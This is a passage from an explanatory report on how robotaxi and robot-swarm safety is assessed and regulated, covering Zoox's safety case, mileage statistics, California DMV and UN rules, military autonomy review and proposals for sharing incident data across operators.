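Zoox makes a safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures only after updating the safety case and checking that the estimated total still meets its target of being "significantly safer" than human drivers on similar roads. Some emergencies are so rare that they hardly affect the total, so the car must also do at least as well as a typical human driver in a separate set of simulated emergencies. Finally, people supervise the new software in converted test cars before Zoox releases it to driverless cars.

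Outsiders can assess this method but not its result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't define "significantly" or publish its fleet's current figure. The smoke recall was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months.

Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. This is plausible for crashes, because at the human rate in the IIHS study, people would have about 12 police-reportable crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a large difference. It is much less plausible for deaths. Even if nobody has died in 3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 100 per 100 million miles, about 90 times the national rate for human drivers. Zoox's estimate for deaths must therefore depend almost entirely on its models.

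Like any crash rate, the total is also a poor measure of the safety of the fleet as a whole, because it would not change if a network failure stopped all 105 cars in traffic and nobody hit them. Zoox monitors the fleet and can restrict, pause or ground it if an unexpected risk appears, but this helps only after someone notices the problem.

### Requirements for a whole swarm

A per-robot estimate is even less adequate for a swarm, because nobody programs the group's behaviour directly. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) adapts a process for machine learning to swarms and illustrates it with a robot cloakroom. Designers define the scope, set safety requirements, specify the test data, design the robots' rules, verify the resulting behaviour and deploy the swarm. Each of the six stages contributes part of the safety case, and designers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

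Most of the example requirements apply to the group:

- At most 10% of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery area at any time.
- If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number standing still may rise by at most 10%.
- At most five robots may ask a trained worker for help at once, and each worker monitors 5 to 20 robots.

If the number of requests is limited, designers must decide what any robot over the limit should do while it waits. Waymo's cars in San Francisco faced this problem when a power cut led to a backlog of requests. A robotaxi operator could use Zoox's method to estimate the risk per mile and also set limits on the whole fleet. For example, it could require that no more than 2% of its cars block traffic at once, even if the network fails.

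The example's requirements cover communication faults in a tenth of the robots and motor faults in half of them, but not shared faults, such as a bad update or a failed server, that could affect every robot. The example also has little evidence to support it so far. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked nearly all of them in a simulated copy of a laboratory 4 metres square. Abeywickrama and Wilson acknowledge that they have not yet published a worked example of the whole process.

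### Who decides

The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless cars, so companies largely decide for themselves when a car is ready. NHTSA encourages companies to publish safety assessments but doesn't approve or comment on them, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The agency can investigate defects and order recalls after release. Zoox needed NHTSA's permission in advance only because its robotaxi lacks the manual controls that federal rules require.

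| Rules | Who judges before release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | The maker | In force |
| California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| European Union | An approval authority | In force since 2022, later amended |
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | Adopted June 2026 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Depends on national law | Adopted June 2026; countries must write it into their own rules |
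| China's draft standard | Depends on the final rules | Draft completed 16 June 2026, with no approval reported by 9 July |

California requires a safety case before it issues a permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 subjects the case must address, from vehicle maintenance to remote assistance. The DMV reviews the contents and may consult outside experts. It must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, before it approves commercial service.

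A company also has to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can start a commercial robotaxi service. That is enough testing to reveal a very unsafe car. At the crash rate the Michigan researchers measured in simulation, Autoware would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles. But a car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash up to 60 times per million miles, about 15 times the human rate for police-reportable crashes. The DMV's judgment therefore depends mostly on the rest of the safety case.

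After approval, the DMV can restrict a service without closing it. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023, after the company's cars blocked traffic and emergency vehicles. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can now order cuts in fleet size, area, road types or hours. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can order them immediately, before it finishes investigating.

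These rules address the fleet more directly than a per-mile target does, but they leave gaps. When a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, the company must report whether other cars in its fleet got stuck at the same time. But a car counts as stuck only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so a car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes while waiting for a remote worker's advice, then drives on, doesn't count. The safety case must also describe how quickly remote workers respond, but the required subjects don't include the response time when hundreds of cars request help at once.

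Emergency officials can also order a company to clear an area, and it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This would not work if a network failure kept the company from reaching its cars. The California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge the rules in court, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

The UN rules on fully autonomous vehicles combine advance checks with monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists what companies must provide, including virtual, track and road tests, a safety case and in-service reports. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects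 Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible because developers could tune a car to pass a fixed test, but it also means two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

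China's draft mandatory national standard addresses the kind of failure reported in Wuhan. According to FintecDaily, it requires a car to respond reasonably with its own systems, without leaving the problem to a remote worker, when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Its effect depends largely on what the final text counts as reasonable. If the press account of Wuhan is right, the cars there did respond on their own, by stopping where they were. The standard would prevent a repeat only if it requires cars to leave the traffic lane when they can still do so safely.

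### The American rule for autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons. It requires realistic tests against an adaptive opponent who uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from its operator. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Weapons that select and attack targets on their own generally need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

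Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that review should continue after a weapon enters service. In his hypothetical example, drones kill several civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses their software. Careful testing had missed the fault. Within a month, several platoons in the region have similar accidents. The first death may be a genuine accident, but prompt reports could have warned the other platoons.

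### Learning from other operators' accidents

Aleksandar Bauranov makes a similar argument about robotaxis in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026). In October 2023 a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another driver had hit, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked cars. In aviation, by contrast, after an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, airlines around the world had to train their pilots to recover from stalls at high altitude.

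Bauranov proposes that NHTSA define common incident categories and collect reports of near misses, sensor failures and remote interventions as well as crashes. Independent analysts would publish findings on the most significant incidents. Congress would also let NHTSA issue safety directives to every operator. When one company's car showed a dangerous behaviour, all the others would have to test for it, fix it if necessary and show by a deadline that they had done so. Companies could report near misses confidentially and without punishment, as pilots have done since 1976 through a system run by NASA.

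One objection is that operators run different software, so a fault in one company's code may not exist in another's. Bauranov answers that a directive would describe what the car did and leave each company to find its own solution. This also avoids giving every fleet the same fix, which could introduce the same new fault into all of them.

A more serious objection is that most repeated failures happen within one company. Bauranov estimates that Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after its recall, and a directive to Zoox would not have stopped them. The proposal would still have helped if NHTSA had made Waymo show that its fix worked, but that requires strong supervision of one operator more than sharing among several operators.

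Bauranov notes practical obstacles too: Tesla resists standardised reporting, and NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025 while its stated policy was to remove regulatory barriers. Near-miss reports would also be a poor way to rank companies, because those that monitor their cars closely would report more.

### Release with monitoring, or proof first

Waymo says it judges a car's readiness before release and then uses service data to confirm the prediction. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents the criteria for readiness. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), who work for the company, describe how it assesses the remaining risk separately for different categories of hazard. Zoox also started with a small fleet and compared its record with the predictions. Both companies therefore reject the charge that they release cars simply to find out whether they are safe.

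Critics object that the company makes the prediction, sets the target and checks the result, while passengers and bystanders bear the risk if the prediction is wrong. Bauranov compares this self-certification with the early years of aviation. Monitoring also detects a fault only after it has affected someone, and a fault shared across the fleet may go unnoticed until a hundred cars have stopped.

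No company can prove statistically before release that its car kills no more people than human drivers do, because that would take 275 million miles without a death. Critics can more reasonably ask for a published target, an independent review of the safety case and a limit on how much harm the fleet can do before the next review.

A regulator could calculate such a limit. Suppose it thinks a new design might, at worst, kill people at ten times the human rate, and it will accept an expected 0.1 deaths before the next review. The fleet may then drive about 920,000 miles, which would take 100 cars about six and a half weeks at 200 miles a day each. Human drivers would have three or four police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a fleet with 20 would stand out, though its death rate would still be unknown.

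Before allowing the fleet to grow from 100 cars to 1,000, the regulator should also ask for evidence about the larger fleet. The operator could cut the network link to 1,000 simulated cars and show how many would block traffic, and for how long.
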